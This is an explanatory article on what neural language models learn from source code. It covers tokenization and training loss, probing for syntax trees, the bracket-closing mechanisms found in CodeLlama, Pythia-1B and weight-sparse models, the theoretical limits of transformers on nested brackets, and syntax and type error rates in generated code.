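# What neural language models learn from programming languages and bytecode

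## How a program becomes training text, and what grammar and meaning are

A neural language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Developers train most current models on web pages, books, papers and source code, which is the text that programmers write in languages such as Python, Java or C. A model trained wholly or partly on programs is called a code model. Some developers also include the output of compilers, which few people ever read.

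Researchers disagree about what this training leaves in a model. It may pick up only the look of programs, or also the rules behind them and some record of what programs do when they run. It may even come to reason better in ordinary English. Following the experiments takes a few ideas from machine learning and a few from the theory of programming languages, and one very small function, f(x) = x*2+1, will carry most of them. A Python programmer could write it on one line:

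```python
def f(x): return x*2+1
```

### From source file to tokens

To a language model this line is text like any other, collected and filtered before training. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe that process for StarCoder2, a family of open code models, in *Name of the Stack v2*. They started from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code, and extracted the latest version of the main branch of each GitHub repository. They removed duplicates and identified the licence and programming language of each file. Then they removed files with more than 100,000 lines, files generated by a program, files with very few letters, and files full of encoded data. HTML shrank from about 2,420 gigabytes to 99. The collection spans 619 languages. None of these filters compiles or runs a file, so a file with a missing bracket can get through, and what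 a program returns appears in the training text only where somebody wrote it down.

The next step cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. Most tokenizers find their units by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes a vocabulary of about 250,000 pieces. The team derived it from 25.2 gigabytes of text, including 4.2 gigabytes of code and structured data. Their first attempt was less efficient on Python and JSON than the tokenizers of other open models, so they added more of both to the sample.

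BPE goes by frequency alone. A compiler also begins by cutting a program into tokens, but it follows the language's own definition of a word. Here are the compiler's cut of the example and one plausible BPE cut, with ␣ for a space:

```
compiler:  def | f | ( | x | ) | : | return | x | * | 2 | + | 1
BPE:       def | ␣f | (x | ): | ␣return | ␣x | * | 2 | + | 1
```

The BPE piece `(x` joins a bracket to a variable name, and `):` joins two punctuation marks with different functions. The K2-Horizon tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 2048 takes two tokens. It also has special markers for fill-in-the-middle training, in which the model receives the beginning and end of a file and generates the middle.

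Finally, the developers pack the tokens into sequences of fixed length. K2-Horizon uses 8,192 tokens per sequence in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The open model Beam uses 16,384, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Predicting the next token

Pretraining consists of one exercise, repeated trillions of times. The model receives the tokens a₁ to aᵢ₋₁ and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for position i. The training software then looks up the token that really comes next and computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability that the model gave it. For a text of n tokens the loss is:

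```
L = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),   summed over i = 1 … n
```

With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is in bits per token. The loss is one bit if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, three bits if it gave 1/8, and zero if it gave 1. Training software normally uses the natural logarithm, which only changes the scale. As Millière (2024) describes in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the model starts out no better than chance, and after each prediction training adjusts its parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error.

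After `def f(x)`, Python's grammar allows only a colon or an arrow that introduces the return type. A model that has learned this can put nearly all its probability on those two and have a small loss. After `x*2+`, the grammar allows many continuations, and a model that gives `1` a probability of a quarter has a loss of two bits if `1` comes next. The formula has no term for grammar or meaning. Probability placed on an impossible continuation adds as much to the loss as the same probability placed on a sensible one that turns out to be wrong. If a trained model closes its brackets, it does so because predicting the closing brackets lowered the loss during training.

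A model passes each token through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Beam has 52 layers, and each computes 5,120 numbers per token. Researchers examine these hidden states to find out whether a model has anything like a grammar.

### Syntax, types and semantics

By syntax Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, mean structure and grammar as opposed to meaning. For a programming language, syntax is an explicit set of rules that says which strings are well-formed programs. A parser applies those rules, and from a text that satisfies them it builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows which parts contain which:

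```
function f
├── parameter: x
└── return
    └── +
        ├── *
        │   ├── x
        │   └── 2
        └── 1
```

The multiplication is below the addition in the tree, so it happens first. In the tree for `x*(2+1)`, the addition is below the multiplication. Neither tree has a node for a bracket or a colon, because the tree's structure already shows what those marks express.

Type rules determine which operations are allowed on which kinds of value. Python, for example, can add two integers but not an integer and a piece of text. A type checker applies these rules without running the program. The Java compiler always does this, while for Python a separate, optional tool does it.

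Semantics is what a program does, and one can define it by how each step changes the program state, that is, the values of all variables and the position reached at one moment of execution. When f runs on 3, x holds 3, the multiplication gives 6, the addition gives 7, and the function returns 7. Five versions of the function's body show what each kind of test can catch:

| Body of f | Parser | Type checker, with x declared an integer | Run with x = 3 |
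|---|---|---|---|
| `return x*2+1` | accepts | accepts | 7 |
| `return x*2+` | rejects | cannot start | cannot start |
| `return x*2+"1"` | accepts | rejects | stops with an error |
| `return x*2-1` | accepts | accepts | 5 |
| `return x+x+1` | accepts | accepts | 7 |

`x*2+1` has a syntax tree of the same shape as `x*2-1`, which means something different, and a different tree from `x+x+1`, which means the same thing for every integer. A model could therefore master the grammar and still be wrong about what a program does, so an experimenter has to test the two separately. Running a program shows only what it does on the chosen input. For example, `x*2+1` and `x*3+1` both return 1 when x = 0. The meaning of a program is also not always exact, because C leaves the behaviour of some constructs undefined and different compilers may treat them differently.

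A program starts as source code and can be translated into other forms. An intermediate representation (IR), such as LLVM IR, is what a compiler turns source code into before it produces machine code. Bytecode is a compact list of instructions for a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a processor. The Python bytecode for f loads x and 2 onto a stack, multiplies them, loads 1 and adds it to the product. Machine code is the sequence of numbers that a physical processor executes, and assembly is its human-readable form.

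### How code differs from English as training data

English has no official parser. Casalnuovo and colleagues use the sentence "They saw the building with a telescope", in which the telescope may belong to the building or to the people looking at it. Linguists draw a different tree for each reading, whereas the text of a program yields one tree. English grammar is also a theory about what people do, and people break its rules, but a compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules. Anyone with a computer can also run f to see whether it is right, which nobody can do with a paragraph of English.

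Code also contains a lot of English, in comments and names. Renaming a function from `f` to `double_plus_one` doesn't change what Python computes, but it gives a language model a description of the function. This complicates experiments on meaning, because a model may predict what a function returns from its name rather than its code.

The most studied difference between code and English is that code is more repetitive. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) tested whether statistical tools that worked for English would also work for programs. They took ten Java projects and a body of C code, removed the comments, and compared them with two standard collections of English. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few preceding tokens by counting how often each sequence occurred in the training text. They trained on 90 percent of a collection,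 measured the loss on the remaining 10 percent, and averaged over ten such splits. For English, the loss fell from about 10 bits per word with no context to just under 8. For Java, it also fell with more context, leveled off once the model used three or four tokens, and in some cases dropped below 2 bits. A loss of 8 bits is equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely words, and a loss of 2 bits to choosing among four.

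To test whether Java is more predictable than English only because it is a simpler language, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from the others', although they all share the same grammar, so projects have habits of their own beyond the grammar. This doesn't show how much of the gap between Java and English comes from grammar. Casalnuovo and colleagues tested that directly by removing the words that mainly serve structure (keywords, operators and punctuation in Java; articles, conjunctions and pronouns in English). In another experiment, they gave the models explicit syntax trees for both languages. Java remained significantly more repetitive than English.

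Casalnuovo and colleagues attribute the rest of code's repetitiveness to people choosing familiar forms because code is hard to read and write. They found similar repetition in English written by foreign learners, legal English and technical English. They acknowledge that this fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) confirms the gap, putting it at roughly 2 to 5 bits per token across five programming languages, three natural languages and several types of model, including neural ones. The exact size means less than it seems to, because a semicolon counts as a token and is almost always easy to predict. Developers, including the K2 Team, now often measure loss in bits per byte so that the figure does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. By 2017 the idea that code is predictable had become a general research programme. *A Survey of Machine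 Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes the "naturalness hypothesis", which holds that software is a form of human communication with statistical patterns that tools can exploit.

A model that only counts short sequences, and represents neither syntax trees nor program state, predicts code rather well. A low loss on code is therefore weak evidence that a present-day model has learned either grammar or meaning.

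### How much code goes into recent models

The share of code in pretraining data varies widely. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, trained a specialised code model on equal amounts of code and other text. General-purpose models use less code. The Allen Institute for AI raised its share from about 2 percent, going by the token counts in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), to nearly 7 percent in *Olmo 3* (2025). *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the mixtures of several other open models, including SmolLM3 and Marin, and also uses C4, an older collection of cleaned web text with no code.

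| Model | Code, as share of pretraining tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LoopCoder-v2 | 50% of 18 trillion | Yang and colleagues |
| Beam | 35.5% of 23.8 trillion | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| K2-Horizon, the mix behind the production models | 25% (13.4% source code, 11.6% synthetic code reasoning) | *K2-Horizon* |
| SmolLM3, first stage | 12.0% | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
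| Olmo 3 | 6.9% of 5.9 trillion | *Olmo 3* |
| Marin, first phase | 6.1% | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
| OLMo 2 | about 2% of 3.9 trillion | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |

These percentages are not all measured the same way. The Olmo 3 figure covers only code from GitHub. The code half of LoopCoder-v2's training data includes Markdown (8.7 percent of code tokens), which is mostly English prose with formatting marks, and HTML (3.7 percent). Some models also train on the same code several times. Beam's 8.4 trillion code tokens come from 3.6 trillion distinct ones, and Olmo 3 trains on its GitHub collection about three times.

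Much of the newer material was not written by programmers. The K2 Team had another language model create 259 million programming tasks and then solve many of them with its reasoning written out. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists summaries of code, commit messages, generated tests, code reviews and translations between programming languages, alongside raw files and web pages that contain code. Such data mixes English and code, often with the same content in both, so if a model trained on it improves at English tasks, the programs themselves may not be the reason.

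The languages are also unevenly represented. Java and Python each make up about a tenth of the code in LoopCoder-v2's training data, while 93 smaller languages together make up 30.5 percent. The training data for StarCoder2's largest model included about 200 gigabytes of Java and less than 2 of Julia, a language for scientific computing.

### A formal language with dialects

A formal language is a set of strings defined by explicit rules, and every programming language is one. Programming languages are also a little like dialects, since Python, Java and C all have variables, assignments, loops and function calls but write them differently. There is some statistical support for this comparison. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that programming languages are closer to one another than to English, with Haskell somewhat closer to English than the rest. The comparison is limited, because speakers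 of neighbouring dialects can mostly understand each other, whereas a Java compiler rejects the Python line for f.

The analogy is useful because it leads to three questions that experiments can address:

1. Does a model internalise the grammar? It might track something like the syntax tree, or it might lean on sequences it has met many times. Code repeats itself so much that the second can pass for the first. Unfamiliar programs help to separate them. Linguists have done this for English with grammatical nonsense sentences, and with code an experimenter can rename every variable or nest brackets deeper than programmers usually do.
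2. Does it represent the languages jointly? If it does, a loop in Python and the same loop in Java should produce similar hidden states, and damage to the parts of the model that handle one should hurt the other.
3. Does the knowledge carry over to natural language? Here one needs models that differ only in their code mixture, the share of pretraining tokens that are code, and a set of English tasks to compare them on.

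Behind all three lies an older argument over whether text alone can teach meaning to anything.

### Probes, ablations and interventions

The simplest experiments look only at what a model produces. Millière's survey, which covers English grammar and mostly older models, shows that even these results depend on how the model is tested. When one group of researchers asked GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical, its accuracy was poor. Another group paired each of the same sentences with a version that differed in one word and checked which word the models assigned the higher probability. On most constructions, the models were nearly perfect. The same test can be applied to code by comparing the probabilities of closing brackets after `g([x, 1`, where a square bracket may come next but a round one may not.

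A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that tests whether a model's hidden states record a given property, such as how deep a token sits in the syntax tree. In f, the `2` lies one level deeper than the `1`, although both are plain numbers. To test for depth, a researcher runs the model over thousands of functions, saves the hidden state of every token at one layer, and uses a parser to compute each token's true depth. The researcher then trains the probe to predict depth from the saved hidden states. If it does well on functions it has not seen, the hidden states contain information about depth that the probe can extract.

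A probe's success at recovering depth from hidden states does not show that the model uses depth, for two reasons. First, the probe is itself trained, and a powerful one may work out the depth from surface cues or memorise its examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check, described by Millière, that trains the same probe on shuffled labels, where only memorisation can help, and measures how much better it does on the real ones. Second, even with a perfect probe, a hidden state holds thousands of numbers computed from the text, and many facts about the text may be recoverable from them without affecting any prediction. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from a model's hidden states and found that information a probe can easily recover does not always matter much to the model's performance. Millière therefore treats probing results as an upper bound on what a model could be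 using.

An ablation tests what a model uses by removing part of the model or of its training data. Zeroing a component may make the model worse at everything, so researchers also have to check tasks that the component should not affect, or remove another part of the same size for comparison. When they change the training data, the difficulty is noise. To test a change to Beam's data, Reflection's researchers trained a series of smaller models with and without the change and calculated how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. They counted only differences above 5 percent, since smaller ones could come from the random starting point of training or from sampling.

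A causal intervention leaves the component in place and edits the values it holds. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read from a small network whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Where the network was about to choose the wrong verb form, they shifted its hidden state slightly so that the probe's output moved towards the right answer, and the network's choices improved. The same method can be applied to programs by editing the hidden state so that a probe counts one fewer open bracket, then checking whether the model closes the expression too early. A large edit can produce a hidden state that no real program would cause, and the model's behaviour is then weak evidence of how it handles real code.

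## Grammar: how models represent syntax trees and close brackets

In the syntax tree of `x*2+1`, the multiplication sits below the addition, although none of the five tokens marks this. If a model's hidden states record the tree anyway, a small probe should be able to rebuild it from them. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) tested this on five models and three programming languages. The models were small, with 6 or 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and four of the five were trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Current models are far larger and mostly predict from left to right.

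### Rebuilding a syntax tree

A probe outputs numbers, so the researchers need to write each tree as lists from which they can rebuild it. They first give every branching node two children. The node for a sum has three (left operand, plus sign, right operand), so the last two go under an extra node with the empty label ∅. A node with only one child merges with that child. Then, for each pair of neighbouring tokens, they find the lowest node that contains both and record its height in one list and its label in another. A third list holds labels for tokens that form a complete construct by themselves, such as `break`, which is a whole statement.

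Here is what the scheme gives for `x*2+1` and for `1+x*2`, which computes the same thing with a different tree:

```
x*2+1    pair:     x *      * 2    2 +      + 1
         height:   2        1      3        1
         label:    product  ∅      sum      ∅

1+x*2    pair:     1 +      + x    x *      * 2
         height:   4        3      2        1
         label:    sum      ∅      product  ∅
```

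Splitting the code repeatedly at the largest height recovers the tree. In `x*2+1`, the largest height is the 3 between `2` and `+`, so the first split gives `x*2` and `+1`. The same rule then splits `x*2` after the `x`, and deleting the ∅ nodes restores the original tree. Only the order of the heights matters, so 20, 5, 90 and 7 would give the same tree as 2, 1, 3 and 1.

The probe multiplies each token's hidden state h by a matrix B with 128 rows. The rows are at right angles to one another and have length one, so B picks out 128 directions in the hidden state without stretching any of them. The probe then reads the height for two neighbouring tokens as the squared distance between their projections:

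```
height(i−1, i) = ‖ B·h(i−1) − B·h(i) ‖²
```

The probe chooses the node's label by comparing the direction of the difference between the two projections with one learned vector per label. Training adjusts B and the label vectors on 20,000 pieces of code per language, penalizing wrong labels and pairs of heights in the wrong order. B has about 98,000 entries and the probe has no layers of its own, so it has little capacity to work out a parse by itself.

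Hernández López and colleagues score a rebuilt tree by comparing its nodes with those of the true tree. A node counts as correct only if it has the right label and covers exactly the right stretch of tokens. The F1 score combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe found. As controls, they trained the same probe on CodeBERT's token embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, and on a copy of CodeBERT whose layers had random weights. The table shows F1 at each model's best layer.

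| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa (trained on English only) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Control: random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Control: token embeddings only | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

In Python and JavaScript the probe scores roughly twice as high on trained models as on the controls, so most of what it finds comes from the models' training. But RoBERTa, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, scores higher than CodeBERTa in both languages, so much of the score reflects something models can also learn from English text, perhaps which neighbouring tokens belong together. CodeBERT's lead over RoBERTa, about 7 points in Python, better estimates what training on code adds, though the two models differ in other ways too.

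The middle layers were best, usually the fourth or fifth in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and the sixth to eighth in CodeT5. The best number of directions was between 64 and 128 out of 768. Fewer directions are too few to represent the tree. With many more, B keeps nearly the whole hidden state, and information unrelated to syntax dominates the distances.

Later work on larger models found a different pattern across layers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) tested how well each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B predicts AST nodes. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the output. The results probably differ in part because the tasks differ. A token such as `return` indicates its node type, so an early layer that encodes little more than the token can predict nodes well,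 but rebuilding a tree also requires the relations between tokens.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that earlier studies assumed too simple a form for the information they were looking for. In its tests, hidden states did not contain enough information to distinguish types of identifier or subtle syntactic differences. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model connects each token with the others, linked names with names and syntax tokens with syntax tokens, but did poorly at linking names with syntax tokens. Larger and fine-tuned models did no better and sometimes did worse. These results are compatible with the AST-Probe scores, since an F1 of 0.75 leaves a good part of the tree wrong. The hidden states of code models seem to contain an approximate tree. Even so, *CoHalLo* (2025) uses the AST-Probe encoding to locate hallucinated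 code in a model's output.

None of these experiments alters a hidden state to see whether the model's output changes. Bracket closing is better suited to that test, because the right answer is exact and the algorithm for finding it is well known.

### What closing a bracket requires

To close brackets correctly, a program can keep a stack, a list on which it adds and removes items only at the end. It adds each opening bracket and removes the newest one when the matching closing bracket arrives. For the expression `g([x, f(1)])` this goes as follows:

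| Text so far | Stack, newest last | Closing bracket that may come next |
|---|---|---|
| `g(` | `(` | `)` |
| `g([x, ` | `( [` | `]` |
| `g([x, f(1` | `( [ (` | `)` |
| `g([x, f(1)` | `( [` | `]` |
| `g([x, f(1)]` | `(` | `)` |
| `g([x, f(1)])` | empty | none |

A program can check the nesting of round brackets with just a counter. With several kinds of bracket, it has to remember which kinds are open and in what order. Theorists call the set of correctly nested strings with k kinds of bracket a Dyck language, and write Dyck(k, D) if the nesting may go no deeper than D. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, explain the interest in such plain strings with a 1963 theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger: one can obtain any language with a context-free grammar, the type that describes most programming-language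 syntax, from a Dyck language by filtering it with simple patterns and relabelling the symbols.

Many tokenizers have single tokens for `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so a model has to predict in one step how many brackets to close.

### Parentheses in CodeLlama

The models in the following experiments are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block of neurons. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value vector the head copies to the current position. Neurons work on one position at a time. Heads and neurons both add their outputs to the token's hidden state, and the last hidden state determines the score of every possible next token. Because the outputs add up, a researcher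 can compute which next token a single head's output favours, a method known as the logit lens.

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, applied it to CodeLlama-7b, a 32-layer code model. They wrote 168 prompts, each with a comment such as `#print a string 12` followed by an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(12`, and checked whether the model's next token had the right number of closing parentheses. It did for 88 percent of the prompts, including all those that needed two or four closing parentheses and 76.2 percent of those that needed three. All the failures had nine to eleven opening parentheses in the prompt, and no prompt that needed four closing parentheses had more than eight, so the model seems to have trouble counting larger numbers of opening parentheses.

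When the answer was `))`, the right token typically ranked among the top ten predictions from layer 18 and first from layer 25. When the answer was three or four parentheses, it ranked first only in the final layers. Attention head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27 both attend mostly to the name of the innermost function still open, so both locate the right place in the line. Head 0 then favours the correct number of parentheses, whereas head 24 always favours two, which helps when the answer is two but hurts when it is three or four. Miller and colleagues only observed the heads and did not switch them off or strengthen them.

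Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, went on to intervene in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters (four sizes of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-7b). All seven always got the answer right when it was one or two parentheses. Most did badly on three and four, and no GPT-2 model got four right. The researchers measured how often each head and neuron, taken alone, ranked the right token above the three other options. They called a component sound if it was right at least 70 percent of the time on more than one of the four tasks.

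Few components were reliable. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were reliable on a single task, six on two, and one on all four. That last one, head 0 in layer 30 again, was right almost 100 percent of the time, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. Most components raise the score of wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one CodeLlama neuron pushes towards `)` when its activation is negative. When its activation is positive, it pushes towards both `)))` and `))))`, so it can't raise the score of one without raising the other's. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

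If that is right, boosting the good heads should fix the errors. RASTEER ranks the heads by how many of the tasks they handle and then by how selectively they favour the right token. It multiplies the output of the top heads by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2.0. The same heads get the same boost whatever the right answer is, so the method can't succeed just by favouring long tokens. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on both three and four parentheses. Boosting sixty brought every model to about 100 percent on every task, except the smallest GPT-2 on four parentheses.

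Boosting the top twenty heads did little harm to performance on other coding tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, CodeLlama went from 30.48 to 29.87 percent, Pythia from 10.36 to 10.97, and Llama2 from 11.58 to 17.07. But in GPT-2 Medium, boosting five heads that matter only for intermediate steps along with the ten good heads cut accuracy from about 100 percent to 4 percent.

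The repair shows that these heads influence the prediction and that the models contained what they needed to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence for how models handle real code, because the test prompts came from the same few templates as the prompts used to choose the heads. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect. The mechanism is also not unique, since in Pythia-6.9b two non-overlapping sets of four heads could each bring accuracy to about 100 percent.

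### Quotes and lists in a sparse model

A head's output and attention pattern leave open how the head computes them, which is hard to trace in an ordinary network because nearly every neuron connects to nearly everything else. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They tested the models on twenty simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit ruined performance on the task.

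One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward block computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the number that detects any mark as its key and the number that distinguishes the marks as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore finds the opening mark, copies its type and predicts a mark of the same type.

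This rule is correct for strings with one opening mark. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also looked for the quote type in an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the two models' hidden states. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. This fits the idea that the ordinary model also records the quote type, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same two steps.

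The circuit for lists is less like a grammar. It chooses between `]` for a flat list and `]]` for a nested one. One attention head detects opening square brackets and averages its detections over all the tokens so far, which gives a measure of depth. A second head compares that average with a threshold to determine whether the list is nested.

The model decides how to close a list using an average over the whole text instead of a stack, and Gao and colleagues predicted two ways to fool it. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list should raise the average, and the model did write `]]` after a flat list. A very long list should dilute the average, and the model wrote only `]` after long nested lists. Dilution also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. A model can therefore close lists correctly in typical code using a rule that isn't part of Python's grammar.

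A third circuit handles types. It predicts whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable called `current`, depending on whether an earlier line set the variable to `set()` or to an empty string. One head copies the variable's name to the position of the `set()` or the empty string, and a later head finds that name and retrieves the value there. Together the heads in effect look up a declaration, though the researchers understood the circuit only partly. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, which makes the method impractical for large models.

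### A stack in Pythia-1B

The strongest evidence for something like a stack comes from Ji and colleagues, who studied Pythia-1B, an ordinary model with a billion parameters whose training text included source code. It has 16 layers with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block each, which makes 144 components. The input was the word `Brackets:` followed by nested brackets of four kinds, up to 16 deep. The researchers removed components one at a time, then restored components to a damaged model until most of its performance came back. They assigned 26 components to five stages:

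| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | the feed-forward block and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Find which kind of bracket is due | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn that kind into a closing bracket | the feed-forward block of layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15 |

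They then fitted a code for the stack to the hidden states. In this code, the hidden state contains a sum of two vectors for each filled position in the stack, one for the position and one for the kind of bracket in it. Six positions and four kinds give 24 directions. When they deleted these directions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Deleting 24 random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. They also deleted the three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets in the components that write the answer. Accuracy fell to 39.3 percent, compared with 60.4 to 61.8 percent for random directions.

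The model's starting accuracy was 61.4 percent, but most of its errors were grammatically legal. Opening brackets made up 77 percent of the errors, and another opening bracket was legal at most of the scored positions. When only the four closing brackets were compared, the model ranked the right one first at 86 percent of positions. The last three feed-forward blocks push the model away from the right answer, and deleting the answer directions from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

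In the same study, a linear probe could predict nesting depth from the hidden states of Pythia-1B before any training, with an R² of 0.864, where 1 would be perfect. Attention in an untrained network presumably still mixes earlier tokens together, which gives a rough count of brackets. For the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket, however, R² rose from 0.034 before training to 0.684 after it. A researcher who probed for depth alone would therefore have credited training with something that the architecture supplies.

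The deletions show that the model's predictions depend on the directions that hold the stack, which probing alone could not establish. But the strings were synthetic, and the researchers did not identify a circuit for brackets in natural text or code. Three heads in layer 7 also mattered at different points in training, one early, another at step 3,000 and the third at the end.

### Nesting without a limit

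A stack can grow without limit, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a fixed-size hidden state. According to Ji and colleagues, Hahn (2020) showed that fixed-size self-attention networks cannot recognise Dyck languages of unlimited depth, and Yao and colleagues (2021) showed that they can if the depth is limited.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) builds a transformer by hand that checks whether brackets are balanced, for one kind of bracket nested at most two deep. The first step matches opening brackets with closing brackets directly next to them. For each remaining bracket, the second step finds the nearest unmatched bracket on each side and checks whether either is its partner. In `(())`, the first step matches the inner pair and the second matches the outer pair. If any bracket is still unmatched, the string is unbalanced.

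*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives a program that checks whether brackets match, for any fixed number of bracket kinds and any fixed depth. It is written in C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. The program counts the opening and closing brackets of each kind at each depth, and reports an error if the closing brackets of some kind ever outnumber the opening ones at the same depth. In `([)]`, the round bracket opens at depth one but closes at depth two, so the program reports an error. The program tracks every combination of kind and depth, so four kinds and depth 16 require counts for 64 combinations. The paper also proves that unlimited depth is hard for the class of models it analyses, even with a single kind of bracket.

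Other theorists get a more positive result by changing the assumptions. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Hayakawa and Sato that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise Dyck languages with any number of bracket kinds if its numerical precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Training does not always find such solutions. In the 2026 paper's experiments, the best of five training runs with a fixed number of layers reached 85 percent accuracy on one kind of bracket and 83 percent on two.

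Limited depth is the case that matters for programs, because people rarely nest brackets dozens deep. The constructions show that weights for a correct bracket grammar exist, but not that training on code finds them. CodeLlama's failures at nine open parentheses and the sparse model's failures on long lists suggest that training often produces a simpler, less reliable method.

### Syntax errors and type errors in generated code

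In common languages, simple rules and partial stacks are enough to produce valid syntax nearly all the time. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) reports no compile-time errors in Python or JavaScript from any model it tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. Python is a good test of syntax because it rejects little else before a program runs. *CodeEval* (2026) finds an average syntax error rate of 1.8 percent in Python, with higher rates for some models, such as 7.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

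In languages that check types before running a program, most rejections come from type errors rather than syntax errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on writing, translating and repairing short programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94 percent of the compilation errors came from failed type checks and 6 percent were syntactic. The type errors included undeclared names, calls with the wrong number of arguments, and functions that might end without returning a value. To avoid these errors, a model has to keep track of code from many lines earlier, and a context-free grammar cannot express the rules involved.

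Results for more recent models are harder to compare because researchers classify errors differently. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) evaluates models on SAP's business programming language, where the "syntax check" also covers declarations and types. Of GPT-5's errors at that check, 43 percent concerned declarations, 41 percent were lexical (wrong words or symbols), and 7.5 percent concerned types. Of Claude Sonnet 4's errors, 55 percent concerned types and conversions, and 17 percent were lexical.

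*RoadmapBench* (2026), in which agents upgrade existing software to a newer version, counts syntax errors, type mismatches and unresolved names together as build errors. Build errors make up 28.3 percent of all failures and 38 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while 58 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were due to code that was present but incorrect. Both were leading models in the spring of 2026 and have since been replaced by newer ones. Syntax errors alone can account for no more than the build error percentages, and probably account for much less.

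Large models still make many syntax errors in rare languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, on programming in languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. In the better documented ones, such as Brainfuck, compile errors accounted for 15 to 20 percent and wrong results for 35 to 60 percent. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100 percent of attempts failed before the program started, although the prompt contained the language's documentation. A large model's command of grammar therefore seems to depend heavily on how many examples it has seen.

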